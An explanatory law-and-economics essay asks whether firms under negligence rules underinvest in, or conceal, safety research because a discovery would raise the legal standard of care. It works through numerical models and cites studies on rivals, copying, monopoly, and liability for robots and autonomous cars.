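# Do firms that control their own research underinvest in safety research that could reduce their liability?

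## What is the claim, and what law does it rest on?

Tort law governs when the victim of an accident can recover losses from the person or company that caused it. It also gives potential injurers a reason to be careful, and since the 1970s economists have studied tort law mainly for this effect. On the usual account, a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and therefore to fund research on how to do so.

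The claim is that companies that control their own research can have a reason to underinvest in safety research. Under a negligence rule, a company pays for an accident only if it took less care than the law required, so a company that takes the required care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. If its researchers then find a better safety technique, courts may come to expect every careful company to use it. The company would have to spend more on precautions, while the benefit would go to victims whose losses it would not have paid for anyway. It is therefore better off if nobody finds the technique, and it can make that discovery less likely if it controls which safety questions its researchers study and what they publish.

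Richard Posner, a law professor who soon afterwards became a federal appeals judge, gave an early version of the argument in a July 1981 paper for the Ford Motor Company, now in the Reagan Library's *Product Liability (2 of 10)* folder. He was concerned with products already sold. If courts judge old cars by current standards, a new safety device lowers the maker's expected liability on new cars but raises it on old ones, which now look deficient without it. The maker may then leave out a device that is worth more than it costs. A lawyer sent the paper to a White House task force to support limits on state product liability law. The paper was not disinterested, but its logic does not depend on who paid for it. Posner's remedy was to judge each product by the standards of the year it was made. That would protect the maker from this added liability on old cars, but it would not help a company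 worried about the cost of precautions it must buy from now on.

### Negligence and strict liability

Harvard's *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law*, a teaching essay, uses the example of a chimney fire. Sparks from a homeowner's chimney have a 1 percent chance of setting a neighbour's roof alight, and a fire would cost $10,000. The expected loss, the loss multiplied by its probability, is $100. A device that catches the sparks costs $80. Installing it would save society $20 on average, but an owner who will never have to pay for the neighbour's roof saves $80 by not installing it.

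Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the owner faces the full $100 expected loss and buys the $80 spark catcher. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires (the standard of care). Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for that standard in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose from a Manhattan pier and sank with no attendant aboard. The law requires a precaution when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. An owner without a spark catcher is therefore negligent if it costs $80, which is less than the $100 expected loss, but not if it costs $200.

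Suppose the $200 device is the only one on sale. A careful owner spends nothing, and the neighbour bears the risk. If someone discovered an $80 device, that owner would have to buy it, which is an example of the rising-standard effect. A strictly liable owner, who already faces $100 of expected damages, would welcome the same discovery. Real companies usually spend something on care already, so whether they gain or lose depends on how the new technique changes that spending.

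The Hand comparison applies to each further step of care. In another of the Harvard essay's examples, a first coat of fireproof paint costs $30 and cuts the expected loss from $100 to $10. A second coat costs another $30 and removes the last $10. The formula therefore requires only one coat. The remaining $10 is residual harm, the expected harm left after the required care. Under strict liability the homeowner pays $40 for the paint and the residual harm. Under negligence the homeowner pays $30 for the paint, and the neighbour bears the residual harm.

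*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) states this in general terms. Let x be spending on care and p(x) the probability of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care, x\*, minimises x + p(x)h. A strictly liable injurer pays that whole sum and so chooses x\*. If courts set the negligence standard at x\*, injurers also choose x\*, because spending less exposes them to damages and spending more doesn't reduce what they owe. But under negligence the injurer pays only x\*, and victims bear the residual harm p(x\*)h.

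Negligence law therefore does little to limit how much of a risky activity people undertake. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) gives the example of a driver who takes due care but goes out on a whim, since any pedestrian he hurts will have no claim. The 2005 survey extends the point to any conduct that courts cannot readily observe or evaluate, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. Research effort seems to be conduct of this sort, because a court often cannot verify whether a firm put the right amount of effort into research and development (Baumann and Heine, *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition*). Negligence law may thus enforce familiar precautions well but do little to make firms search for new ones.

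Negligence is the dominant rule. Courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. According to Shavell (2024), American courts ask whether an activity is highly dangerous even with reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. Shavell argues for dropping the requirement that the activity be uncommon, which would allow strict liability for dangerous activities that are also widespread.

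### Products liability and punitive damages

Products liability, the law on harm from defective products, mixes the two rules. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body whose Restatements summarise the case law and try to shape it, endorsed strict liability for sellers of defective products, and most states followed. The Institute's 1998 Restatement, which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reproduces for law students, divides defects into three categories. A spark catcher that leaves the factory with a torn mesh has a manufacturing defect, and the maker is liable even if it took all possible care. If the mesh is too coarse across the whole line, the design is defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. A similar test of reasonableness would apply to a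 missing instruction to clean the mesh, which falls under warnings.

So liability labelled "strict" is often negligence in practice. A court that asks whether a safer design was worth its cost is applying the Hand formula, a negligence test, and Schäfer and Müller-Langer (2008), in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*, describe this kind of design liability as negligence in disguise. Under the older test, courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than consumers expect. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that about half of the states have eliminated or restricted that test in favour of weighing risk against utility.

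Design is also where most safety research would produce results. In *Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), the Texas Supreme Court noted that a design-defect claim requires proof of a safer alternative design. Where that rule applies, a company that develops a safer design in its own laboratory also produces part of the proof a future plaintiff would need.

Courts can also award punitive damages, which exceed compensation and punish conduct such as knowingly disregarding a serious risk. In his 1981 paper, Posner would allow them in two situations. The first is concealment, which lowers the injurer's expected liability. Suppose a practice risks a $1,000 injury, with an expected accident cost of $20, and prevention costs $10. If victims identify the injurer only one time in ten, the injurer expects to pay $2 and will not spend the $10. Raising the award to $10,000 restores the incentive. The second is when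 the harm is far greater than the cost of avoiding it, as when a driver on a busy street shuts his eyes to rest them. Posner thought both situations were rare in product cases.

Knowledge is the important feature for research because a study that identifies a hazard can later be used to prove that the company knew about it. According to Baumann and Heine's review of the literature, scholars disagree about whether punitive damages, on balance, stimulate work on safer technology or drive firms away from innovation altogether.

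### Two kinds of research and three decisions

Precaution research looks for cheaper or more effective ways to prevent harm. In the chimney case it produces the $80 spark catcher, and in Hand's terms it lowers B. Hazard research looks for the harms a product or system may cause and how likely they are, and it changes the estimate of P or L. It includes crash tests, toxicology studies and the evaluations that AI developers run on their models. If a study raises the estimated chance of a roof fire from 1 percent to 3 percent, the expected loss rises to $300 and the law now requires the $200 device. If the study lowers the estimate to half a percent, the expected loss falls to $50 and the owner can do without the $80 spark catcher. A company that commissions hazard research does not know beforehand whether the results will raise or lower the expected loss.

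With either kind, a company decides whether to fund the research, whether to disclose the result and whether to adopt what it has learned, and its incentives may differ across these decisions. Baumann and Friehe (2021), in *Strict Liability and Negligence with Search for Precautionary Measures*, study whether a company searches for a better technique at all. They find that strict liability can produce lower social costs than negligence when such a technique is moderately likely to exist and searching is expensive, conditions they associate with new and complex activities. Negligence does better when such a technique is very likely or very unlikely to exist, or when searching is cheap.

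Schäfer and Müller-Langer count disclosure as an advantage of negligence over strict liability. A strictly liable firm has no reason to tell competitors what level of care it has chosen. Negligence trials bring firms' own cost calculations into court, and the resulting precedents spread the knowledge to the rest of the industry. This is an advantage, but the precedents also raise the standard of care for the firm that supplied the information. A firm that foresees this may prefer not to have the information in its files.

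Posner wrote about adoption, which is also the issue in the California litigation in which patients accuse the drug maker Gilead of holding back a safer HIV drug it had already found. *Innovative Negligence Rules* (Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni, 2014) shows that when courts cannot verify the cost of adopting a new technology, parties may adopt too little or too much of it. The paper proposes a different standard of care for those who have adopted the technology.

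### What counts as underinvestment

A company underinvests when it spends less on research than the amount that would minimise the sum of research costs, precaution costs and expected harm. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, use this idea in a model of a robot manufacturer. They treat research as a durable precaution, meaning that the manufacturer pays for it once and the knowledge lasts. Expected harm falls in proportion as research spending, r, rises, and spending is efficient when the last dollar of research reduces expected harm by one dollar.

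Suppose that precaution costs are fixed and that expected harm, in millions of dollars, is 100 divided by r, where r is research spending in millions. Spending $5 million on research leaves $20 million of expected harm, for a total of $25 million. Spending $20 million leaves $5 million of harm and gives the same total. The total is lowest, at $20 million, when the company spends $10 million, so a company that spends $5 million is underinvesting. But if the activity were safer, so that expected harm was only 4 divided by r, the best amount would be $2 million, and spending $5 million would be too much. A small research budget therefore doesn't prove underinvestment. To prove it, one has to show that the next dollar of research would save society more than a dollar but save the company less than a dollar.

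Economists had other explanations for such a gap before anyone proposed the rising-standard effect. One is that some victims cannot bargain with the maker. Posner imagines a $100 product and a $10 improvement that would spare each buyer $11 in expected accident costs. The maker can add the improvement and raise the price by between $10 and $11, which leaves both sides better off even without liability. A bystander buys nothing from the maker and so cannot pay for the improvement through the price. Customers may be little better off than bystanders if they cannot tell safe sellers from dangerous ones. In Shavell's 1980 article, diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but not how often a particular one does, so a careful restaurant cannot charge more for its care.

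The other standard explanation for underinvestment is that rivals can copy a firm's research. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, points out that an entire industry can miss a worthwhile precaution because no single firm gains enough from investigating it. Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen (2014), in *It's All in the Mix!*, consider copying together with harm to outsiders and propose pairing liability with research subsidies.

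In both of these explanations, the company's return on safety research is too small but not negative, so it would have no reason to refuse a finished technique offered for free, to use or ignore as it liked. Under the liability argument, it might refuse, and might even pay to keep the technique out of circulation, because once courts learn of the technique the company is no longer free to ignore it. Raising the damages for negligence would not obviously help, since a company that meets the standard does not pay them. All of these pressures can act on one company at once, so its research budget is poor evidence of which one is at work. How it handles a finished technique can be better evidence. A company worried only about copying would keep the technique secret and use it, and a company that merely found it too expensive would have little reason to hide it. Keeping a technique secret and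 not using it fits the liability argument better than either of the other explanations, though a company may also shelve a technique to protect the sales of an older product.

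## When does a liable firm gain or lose by finding a safer technique?

When precautions become cheaper, a company that already meets a negligence standard saves money on the ones it buys now, but courts may start to require more of them.

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, imagines an injurer who can choose among three levels of care. With no care, expected accident losses are 15. Moderate care costs 3 and leaves expected losses of 10, and high care costs 6 and leaves 8. Moderate care has the lowest sum of care costs and expected losses, 13, so a court that weighs costs against risks requires it, and a careful injurer spends 3.

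Shavell's example contains no research, but suppose someone finds a way to provide high care for 4.5 instead of 6. High care now has the lowest total cost, 12.5. A strictly liable injurer pays that whole total, so it gains 0.5, the same as society. Under negligence, the court now requires high care, so a careful injurer must spend 4.5 instead of 3 and loses 1.5. The victims gain 2, because their expected losses fall from 10 to 8.

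### A model of care and harm

A model in which care can take any value shows when such losses arise. In this model, a company that takes no precautions causes expected harm of H a year to outsiders. Each unit of care costs c. With x units, the company spends cx and expected harm falls to H × e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. Each unit therefore removes about 63 percent of the remaining expected harm. Doubling the effectiveness of each unit has the same effect as halving its cost, so a fall in c can represent either kind of improvement.

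Society's total cost is cx + H × e^(−x). The total is lowest when a little more care would cost as much as the harm it prevents, that is, when c = H × e^(−x). Solving for x gives the efficient level of care:

x\* = ln(H/c)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Courts that apply the Hand formula accurately set the standard at x\*, so a company that meets it spends c × ln(H/c). Residual harm, H × e^(−x\*), then equals c, though this equality depends on the particular formula used here for harm. If c is above H, no care is worth its cost and the law requires none.

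With H at $100 million a year, the model gives these figures, in millions of dollars except for the units of care:

| Cost of one unit of care (c) | Required care (x\*) | Required spending | Residual harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.22 | 17.9 | 80 | 97.9 |
| 40 | 0.92 | 36.7 | 40 | 76.7 |
| 20 | 1.61 | 32.2 | 20 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 23.0 | 10 | 33.0 |

A strictly liable company pays the total cost, and a careful company under negligence pays only the required spending.

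### Gains and losses from cheaper care

Suppose research lowers c from $20 million to $10 million. The total cost falls from $52.2 million to $33.0 million, so society gains about $19.2 million a year. A strictly liable company keeps all of that gain. Under negligence, the company's spending falls from $32.2 million to $23.0 million, so it gains about $9.2 million and the victims gain the other $10 million.

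This is enough to cause underinvestment. If the research costs the equivalent of $12 million a year, society gains a net $7.2 million a year from it. A strictly liable company would fund the research, but a company under negligence would lose $2.8 million a year by doing so. The same holds for any project that leads to this discovery and costs between $9.2 million and $19.2 million a year.

Now suppose research lowers c from $80 million to $40 million. Society gains slightly more than before, about $21.2 million, and a strictly liable company again keeps the whole gain. But required spending rises from $17.9 million to $36.7 million, so a company under negligence loses about $18.8 million a year, even if the research was free, while its victims gain $40 million. The company would therefore pay up to $18.8 million a year to keep the technique from being discovered.

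The reason is the rising-standard effect. Each time c halves, the required level of care rises by ln 2, or about 0.69 units. When c falls from 80 to 40, the company saves $8.9 million on the 0.22 units of care it was already buying but pays $27.7 million for the additional 0.69 units. When c falls from 20 to 10, it saves $16.1 million on the 1.61 units it was already buying and pays only $6.9 million for the additional care.

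A small fall in c raises required spending when c is greater than H/e. The derivative of required spending, c × ln(H/c), with respect to c is ln(H/c) − 1, which is negative in that range. With H at $100 million, the boundary H/e is $36.8 million, where the standard requires exactly one unit of care.

Cheaper care raises a company's costs when care is so expensive that the law requires little of it, because the required amount then grows by a larger percentage than the price falls. In this model, that happens when more than about 37 percent of the original harm would remain after the company had taken all the care the law required.

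A large enough breakthrough turns the loss into a gain. For a company that starts with c at $80 million, required spending rises until c reaches $36.8 million, then starts to fall. Spending falls back to its original $17.9 million only when c reaches about $6.5 million, about 92 percent below its starting value. Halving c three times would still leave the company worse off than when it started, although the last two halvings would each save it money. A company that expects steady, modest progress may therefore have more reason to avoid a line of research than one that expects a breakthrough.

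Part of this result depends on the formula for harm. If harm is H/(1 + x), the boundary is at H/4, or $25 million, instead of $36.8 million. If harm is H/x, cheaper care always lowers required spending, and the company never loses. But that formula makes harm unlimited when the company takes no care, which is seldom realistic. Whenever the first bit of care prevents only a limited amount of harm, the law requires no care if its price is high enough. A company in that position spends nothing on care, so a discovery that makes some care worthwhile can only raise its costs. The homeowner who could buy only a $200 spark catcher was in this position.

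Under any of these formulas, the company's gain is smaller than society's by exactly the reduction in residual harm, so the gap is largest for discoveries that would help victims most.

The activities most exposed to this problem are those that remain dangerous despite reasonable care, which is also one of the tests American courts use for strict liability. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990), a Seventh Circuit case about a chemical leak from a railway tank car, Posner, by then a judge, reasoned that where more care would be futile, strict liability gives companies a reason to experiment with other ways of preventing accidents, such as moving the activity or doing less of it. The court nevertheless applied negligence because it thought that careful handling of tank cars could prevent such leaks. This test matches the model only partly. A court can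 find that careful conduct prevents most accidents of one kind, and a common activity with a large residual harm may stay under negligence because it is common.

### When and how the standard changes

The company loses $18.8 million in the model because courts raise the standard after the discovery. If courts left the standard at 0.22 units, the company would buy the same care at half the price and save $8.9 million. Residual harm would stay at $80 million, so the victims would gain nothing.

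Courts could also, in principle, set the standard at 0.92 units before anyone discovered the new technique. The company would then have to spend $73.3 million on care with the old technique. It would do so because being negligent would cost it at least $97.9 million in total. Finding the new technique would save it $36.7 million, more than the $21.2 million the technique is worth to society. A demanding standard that stays fixed can therefore encourage too much research, and it requires very expensive precautions until the research succeeds.

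Formal models confirm that timing matters. In *Strategic R&D Investment Under Liability Law*, Endres and Friehe (2012) find that research incentives under negligence depend on when the policy maker sets the standard and on whether each firm has its own. *Innovation and diffusion in risky industries under liability law* compares a regulator who acts as a leader with one who acts as a follower. Strict liability is better for society with a follower, while negligence is better with a leader if the innovation mainly changes the cost of preventing accidents. Courts seem closer to followers, since they usually set standards of care in lawsuits over past accidents.

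The company's gain also depends on how courts measure care. In the 2013 working-paper version of their article, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni recommend that the negligence standard depend mainly on how safe the injurer is, not on how much it spends. This lets the party that pays for an innovation keep its benefits. Suppose courts always require the company to spend $17.9 million, whatever that money buys. After c falls from 80 to 40, the same budget buys twice as much care, and residual harm falls from $80 million to $64 million. The victims gain $16 million and the company gains nothing, so it has no reason to pay for the research. If courts instead required a fixed level of safety, the company would save $8.9 million.

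The table below compares the annual gains from that same discovery under each arrangement, in millions of dollars, before the cost of the research.

| Rule | Company's gain | Victims' gain | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 21.2 | 0 | 21.2 |
| Negligence, standard rises to the new efficient level | −18.8 | 40.0 | 21.2 |
| Negligence, required level of safety stays fixed | 8.9 | 0 | 8.9 |
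| Negligence, required spending stays fixed | 0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

A fixed safety requirement removes the company's reason to fear finding a safer technique, but it loses more than half of the benefit. Under strict liability, victims gain nothing further because the company already compensates them in full.

### Control of the research agenda

So far the courts have learned of each discovery as soon as the company made it. A company that controls its research agenda may be able to prevent this. It can do the work in its own laboratory, require its researchers to keep the results confidential, and choose not to publish them or apply for a patent, which would make the technique public. Outsiders may have little independent knowledge of what is possible. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, describes AI this way in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that society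 relies heavily on the leading developers to discover and understand the risks.

Suppose the company finds the technique that lowers c from $80 million to $40 million, and courts never learn of it, so they continue to require only 0.22 units of care. The company provides that care at half the cost and saves $8.9 million a year, the same amount as under a fixed safety requirement. It has no reason to take more care, because doing so would cost it money and benefit only the victims.

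If courts do learn of the technique, the company must buy the additional 0.69 units of care for $27.7 million. Let q be the probability that this happens. The company's expected gain from making the discovery, in millions of dollars, is then:

8.9 − 27.7q

The firm's expected gain from the research is zero when q, the chance of exposure, is about 32 percent. Above that, the research does not pay, even if it is free and courts impose no penalty for concealment. If the research costs $4 million a year, the limit drops to about 18 percent.

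The calculation assumes that exposure only changes what the company must do from then on. A court might instead learn of the technique in a lawsuit over an accident and hold the company negligent for not taking the higher level of care. The company would then owe damages for harm it had expected the victims to bear. With 0.22 units of care, expected harm is $80 million a year, so the expected gain from secret research becomes 8.9 − 80q, which is negative once the probability of exposure, q, exceeds about 11 percent. This assumes the company pays ordinary compensation and no punitive damages.

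Stronger penalties for concealment would lower the limit further and discourage secrecy without making open research more attractive. A company that discloses the technique still loses $18.8 million, while a company that never looks for it loses nothing. Unless the penalties also cover failure to look, they can lead a company that would have done the research secretly to do none at all.

By contrast, the discovery that lowers c from 20 to 10 saves the company $16.1 million if it keeps the technique secret and $9.2 million if courts find out and only raise the standard. If courts would do no more than that, research costing less than $9.2 million is profitable whatever the chance of exposure. But the company saves $6.9 million more by keeping the technique secret, which deprives victims of the $10 million reduction in harm. A company may therefore have reason to conceal a safer technique even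 when it has no reason to avoid finding one.

A company can most easily keep a safer technique secret while using it when the technique is a process inside a factory or laboratory. Anyone who buys a machine can see a new guard on it, so the company has to choose between adopting the improvement openly and shelving it. Plaintiffs in California accuse Gilead of shelving its safer drug. A company that foresees this choice might not fund the research.

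### What the model leaves out

The model illustrates how a company can lose from a discovery that benefits society, but it does not estimate how often this happens in any industry. Who gains from a discovery also depends on several of the model's assumptions.

This result assumes that courts judge care accurately. Shavell notes that if courts can misjudge an injurer's care, the injurer may take more than the required care to avoid being wrongly found negligent. Errors also make a careful company pay for some of the residual harm. Suppose the company meets the standard but courts wrongly hold it liable for a fixed share of its accidents. When c falls from 80 to 40, residual harm falls by $40 million, and the company saves that share of the reduction. The saving would exceed the $18.8 million loss only if the share were above 47 percent. A smaller share would reduce the loss but not eliminate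 it.

To be accurate, courts must also know the cost of the new technique, which they cannot always verify, as Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni recognise. A company could therefore disclose the technique but exaggerate its cost. If courts believed that c had fallen only to 70 when it had really fallen to 40, they would require 0.36 units of care. That care would cost the company $14.3 million, less than the $17.9 million it spent before the discovery. So a company that controls cost information might turn a loss into a gain without hiding the technique.

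The distortion also depends on the assumption that a safer technique does not increase sales, since the victims in the model are strangers who buy nothing from the company. If they were customers who knew how dangerous each seller was, they would consider what Shavell's 1980 article calls the "full price", which is the market price plus expected accident losses. After c fell from 80 to 40, a company could charge its customers up to $40 million more in total without raising the full price. That would cover the $18.8 million of additional care and leave the same $21.2 million gain as under strict liability. The distortion returns to the extent that customers cannot tell a safer seller from the rest.

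The company in the model is also solvent and has no rivals. Under strict liability, a company that could not pay all of the damages would save less than the full reduction in harm, so it would not keep the whole social gain from a safer technique. If the company had rivals, its technology could spill over to them. Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram (2008), in *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change*, find that such spillovers distort research incentives less under a suitably set negligence standard than under strict liability.

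Victims in the model can do nothing to protect themselves. In reality they may invent or adopt safer technology, and a negligence rule gives them a reason to do so because they bear any harm that occurs even when the injurer has taken due care. A neighbour who bears this remaining risk of a roof fire, for example, has a reason to look for fire-resistant tiles. Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni therefore recommend strict liability when the injurer can adopt technology that reduces harm, and negligence when the victim can. The argument for strict liability is thus strongest when victims can do little to reduce the risk themselves.

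More detailed published models often give similar results. In *Car accidents in the age of robots*, De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021) study roads shared by human drivers and fully autonomous cars, whose manufacturer can invest in making them safer. They find that strict liability for both drivers and manufacturers leads to more efficient research spending than negligence. In *Innovation in Risky Industries under Liability Law*, Jacob (2015) also finds that the two rules give different incentives when research changes both the cost of care and the level of risk.

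### If courts could judge research

The distortion would disappear if the standard of care included research as well as precautions. Suppose that research costing $10 million a year is certain to lower c from $80 million to $40 million. The research is worth doing because society would gain $21.2 million from it before subtracting its cost. A fully informed court could require the company to do the research and take 0.92 units of care, which would cost the company $46.7 million. If the company skipped the research, it would be negligent even if it took all the care that was worthwhile with the old technique. It would then have to pay for the harm it caused, bringing its total cost to at least $97.9 million. The company would therefore do the research, although it would prefer a standard that didn't require it.

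Shavell makes the same point about excessive activity under negligence. If the standard also covered the amount of activity, injurers would limit it to avoid liability. Goeschl and Pfrommer (2015), in *Learning by Negligence*, summarise a related result from Shavell's work on information. Injurers have the right incentive to learn if the negligence rule covers everything they should have done, including gathering information, but not if it is based only on what they actually knew.

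A court would need more information to set a standard for research than to set one for precautions. Besides comparing the cost and effect of existing techniques, it would have to estimate what a research project would have cost, how likely it was to succeed, and how much safer the result would have been. Guerra and colleagues argue that courts have no direct information about the best rate of technical progress, and that manufacturers are better placed to decide. In their analysis, whoever pays for the harm that remains after everyone has taken due care generally has the incentive to develop safer technology. Under strict liability that is the company, and the court needs to establish only that the company caused the harm and how large the harm was.

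When a company controls its own research, the court's task is harder because the company has much of the evidence about which projects were promising. In the example, the court knew that $10 million of research would lower c to $40 million. If the company never did the research, a court may have no record that shows this.

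## Do rivals, copying and insolvency change the result?

The company in the last section had no rivals, nobody copied its discoveries, and it could pay any damages it owed. *The development of care technology under liability law* (Endres and Bertram, 2006) presented one of the first models of how liability affects the choice of safer technology. Its polluting firms compete, but no firm learns from another's research and every firm can pay its damages in full. Later papers dropped these assumptions, mostly one at a time, and some of the conclusions changed.

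### Copying

A spillover occurs when one firm's research improves another firm's technology. In the two-firm model of *It's All in the Mix!*, by Endres and colleagues, each firm's technology depends on its own research plus a fraction of its rival's. A strictly liable firm considers what its research saves it in pollution control and damages but ignores what that research saves its rival, so it does too little research.

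Suppose one other company, identical to the one in the last section, can copy the technique that lowers the cost of a unit of care from $80 million to $40 million. The technique is now worth $42.4 million a year to society, but the company that discovers it, if strictly liable, still gains only $21.2 million a year, so it would turn down research costing $30 million a year.

The 2008 result by Endres and colleagues, that copying distorts negligence less than strict liability, holds if the negligence standard is close to the second-best level of care, which is the best level attainable given that copying discourages research. A likely reason is that a firm with poor technology also takes less care under strict liability, and so gains less from a technique that makes care cheaper, while a fixed standard under negligence keeps it from cutting back. If courts required 0.92 units of care from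 the outset, the technique would save its discoverer $36.7 million a year, and the $30 million project would go ahead. But if courts raised the standard only after the discovery, the discoverer would lose $18.8 million a year, as before.

Research subsidies can make up for copying. With full information, either liability rule produces the best outcome if the government pays each firm, per unit of research, what that research is worth to the other firm. But firms differ in how much they gain from their research. If the government cannot tell them apart, it has to offer both firms the same subsidy and the same standard, and then neither strict liability nor an ordinary emission standard produces the best outcome.

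*It's All in the Mix!* proposes a "double negligence" rule, under which a firm escapes liability only if its emissions are low enough and its technology is good enough. In the paper's numerical example, a unit of research costs one firm 100,000 and the other 200,000. The government sets both thresholds at the levels best for the low-cost firm and the subsidy at the level best for the high-cost firm. The low-cost firm complies because it earns 466,393 by meeting the thresholds and 442,635 by ignoring them. The high-cost firm accepts liability because it would earn 312,612 by complying and 369,377 by not complying. Since it then pays for all the harm it causes, it also chooses the right amount of research.

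To apply this rule, the government must know the damage, the cost of pollution control and the extent of copying. According to the paper, wider uncertainty might shift the ranking in favour of strict liability. The government must also choose the technology threshold before firms do their research, but a company that controls its research may be the only one that knows what is achievable.

Hemel describes knowledge about precautions as a public good, because it is hard to keep others from using it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. In his example, a tugboat owner faces an expected loss of 10 and can buy a radio for 7. The radio will cut the loss to either 1 or 9, with equal probability. It saves only 5 on average, so the owner would not buy it without knowing more. A study costing 2 would show which figure is right. The owner would then buy the radio if it cuts the loss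 to 1, for a total of 8, and otherwise bear the original loss of 10. These outcomes average 9, and the study raises the total to 11, compared with 10 for doing nothing. Even a strictly liable owner would therefore skip the study, although it would be worth its cost if three owners used the result.

After an accident, both sides have enough at stake to pay for such evidence, so Hemel, like Schäfer and Müller-Langer, counts on court judgments to supply the missing knowledge.

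A firm might also share its technique willingly. Endres and Friehe (2011), in *Incentives to diffuse advanced abatement technology under environmental liability law*, find that when a technique makes every level of pollution control cheaper, the incentive to share it is right under strict liability and too weak under negligence. This may be because, on the figures above, a strictly liable rival would pay up to $21.2 million a year for the technique, while a rival under negligence would pay nothing for a technique that obliged it to spend $18.8 million more. Negligence can do better when the technique makes light control cheaper but thorough control more expensive, perhaps because such a technique need not raise the standard.

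### Rivals and outside inventors

When a market has only two firms, each may do research partly to influence the other. In their 2012 model, Endres and Friehe find that research under strict liability follows the usual theory of strategic investment, in which a firm spends more or less depending on how it expects its rival to react. Under negligence it probably does not, because incentives also depend on how the negligence standard is designed and whether precautions are durable.

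A firm could use the standard against its rival. Suppose the discoverer patents the technique and refuses to license it, and courts then require 0.92 units of care from everyone. The discoverer spends $18.8 million more a year, but its rival, still using the old technique, spends about $55 million more. If the rival leaves the market or raises its prices, the discoverer may recover more than it lost. This works only if courts apply one standard to the whole industry. If they judged each firm by the technology it had, the rival would still have to take only 0.22 units of care.

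A rival's research also weakens a company's control over what courts learn. Let s be the probability that the rival finds and patents the technique if the company does not look for it. By finding the technique first, the company loses $18.8 million if the rival would have failed, but saves $36.7 million if the rival would have succeeded and refused a licence. Its expected gain, in millions of dollars and before the cost of research, is:

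36.7s − 18.8(1 − s)

The company's expected gain is positive when s exceeds about 34 percent. But if the company could copy the rival's technique for free, it would save nothing by finding the technique first, and its expected gain would never be positive. The threat of a rival's discovery therefore encourages research only if the rival can keep others from using the result.

A rival under the same negligence rule may have the same reason not to research safety, but an outside inventor does not. A firm that makes spark catchers does not pay for roof fires, and it sells more spark catchers once courts require homeowners to have them. The company facing liability can still hinder outsiders who need its data or access to its equipment, or it can try to buy the invention and shelve it.

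In a large industry, buying the invention to keep it off the market may be too expensive for one company. Suppose an inventor can license the technique to ten identical companies for $5 million a year each, earning $50 million. Each company would lose $23.8 million a year, which is the $18.8 million of additional care plus the fee. No company would pay more than it stood to lose, so none acting alone would offer the inventor as much as the licences would earn. Together the ten would lose $238 million a year, so they could easily afford to buy the invention. An agreement among firms can restore control over the technique that no single firm has. Even an agreement to share all safety patents free of charge, which looks public-spirited, can weaken research by removing the advantage of being first.

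Such agreements protect companies better when they agree not to look for a safety technique than when they agree not to use a known one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without radios, Judge Hand held that following an industry's custom is no defence, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt new devices. Companies that agree not to use a known technique therefore still risk liability. Landes and Posner object that an industry would hardly leave out a device worth much more to its customers than it costs. Hemel replies that the radio case illustrates how a whole industry can lag. He also notes that at least 90 percent of East Coast tugs already had radios, and that later courts have generally not rejected custom as firmly as Hand did.

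### Monopoly

To keep its price high, a monopolist produces less than would be best for society, and strict liability leads it to produce even less. Endres and Friehe (2011), in *The Monopolistic Polluter under Environmental Liability Law*, find that negligence is therefore often better when technology is fixed. In their model, the ranking may reverse when the monopolist also chooses its technology. A firm that meets the negligence standard then cares mainly about how an innovation would change the standard, and because of this rising-standard effect it may have no incentive to invest in cleaner production.

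De Chiara and colleagues study a monopolist that sells autonomous cars, and they attribute part of its underinvestment in research to customer demand. Under negligence, careful human drivers already avoid liability, so they will pay to take fewer precautions but not to reduce accidents. As a result, the manufacturer sells too few autonomous cars and does too little research. The paper suggests that combining strict liability for drivers with negligence for the manufacturer could increase both sales and investment.

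In *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, Langlais and Li (2024) find that neither strict liability nor negligence is best in all cases. They model a monopolist whose research widens the range of conditions in which its robots can run autonomously rather than under human control. Every combination of the two rules for manufacturer and users leads to the right level of care, but the manufacturer may do too much or too little research under any of them. Its market power distorts the number of robots it sells and therefore the return on its research, and liability law is poorly suited to correcting that.

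### When courts set the standard, and for whom

The timing of the standard matters in several of these models. *Innovation and diffusion in risky industries under liability law* models one firm that innovates and one that does not, and favours negligence in some cases where the regulator moves first. Jacob's 2015 article concludes more firmly that, although the way the regulator sets the standard affects how well negligence performs, strict liability still does better, especially when research mainly reduces the level of risk. This fits the simple model, in which victims under negligence get the whole benefit of any reduction in residual harm.

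A car maker also decides when to bring a new technology to market. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, calibrate a model of autonomous vehicles to the American car market. In the model, strict liability that covers part of the harm makes the cars safer in the long run, but it reduces early safety investment and slows adoption. Negligence encourages early investment without reducing long-term safety. This is the clearest result against strict liability among the models of innovation, and it comes from following the product over time instead of comparing outcomes before and after a single discovery.

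Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni propose a separate standard for firms that adopt a new technology, biased upwards or downwards depending on whether the technology reduces or increases expected harm. Without such a standard, a careful injurer under a negligence rule may be slow to adopt a technology that lowers residual harm and quick to adopt one that raises it.

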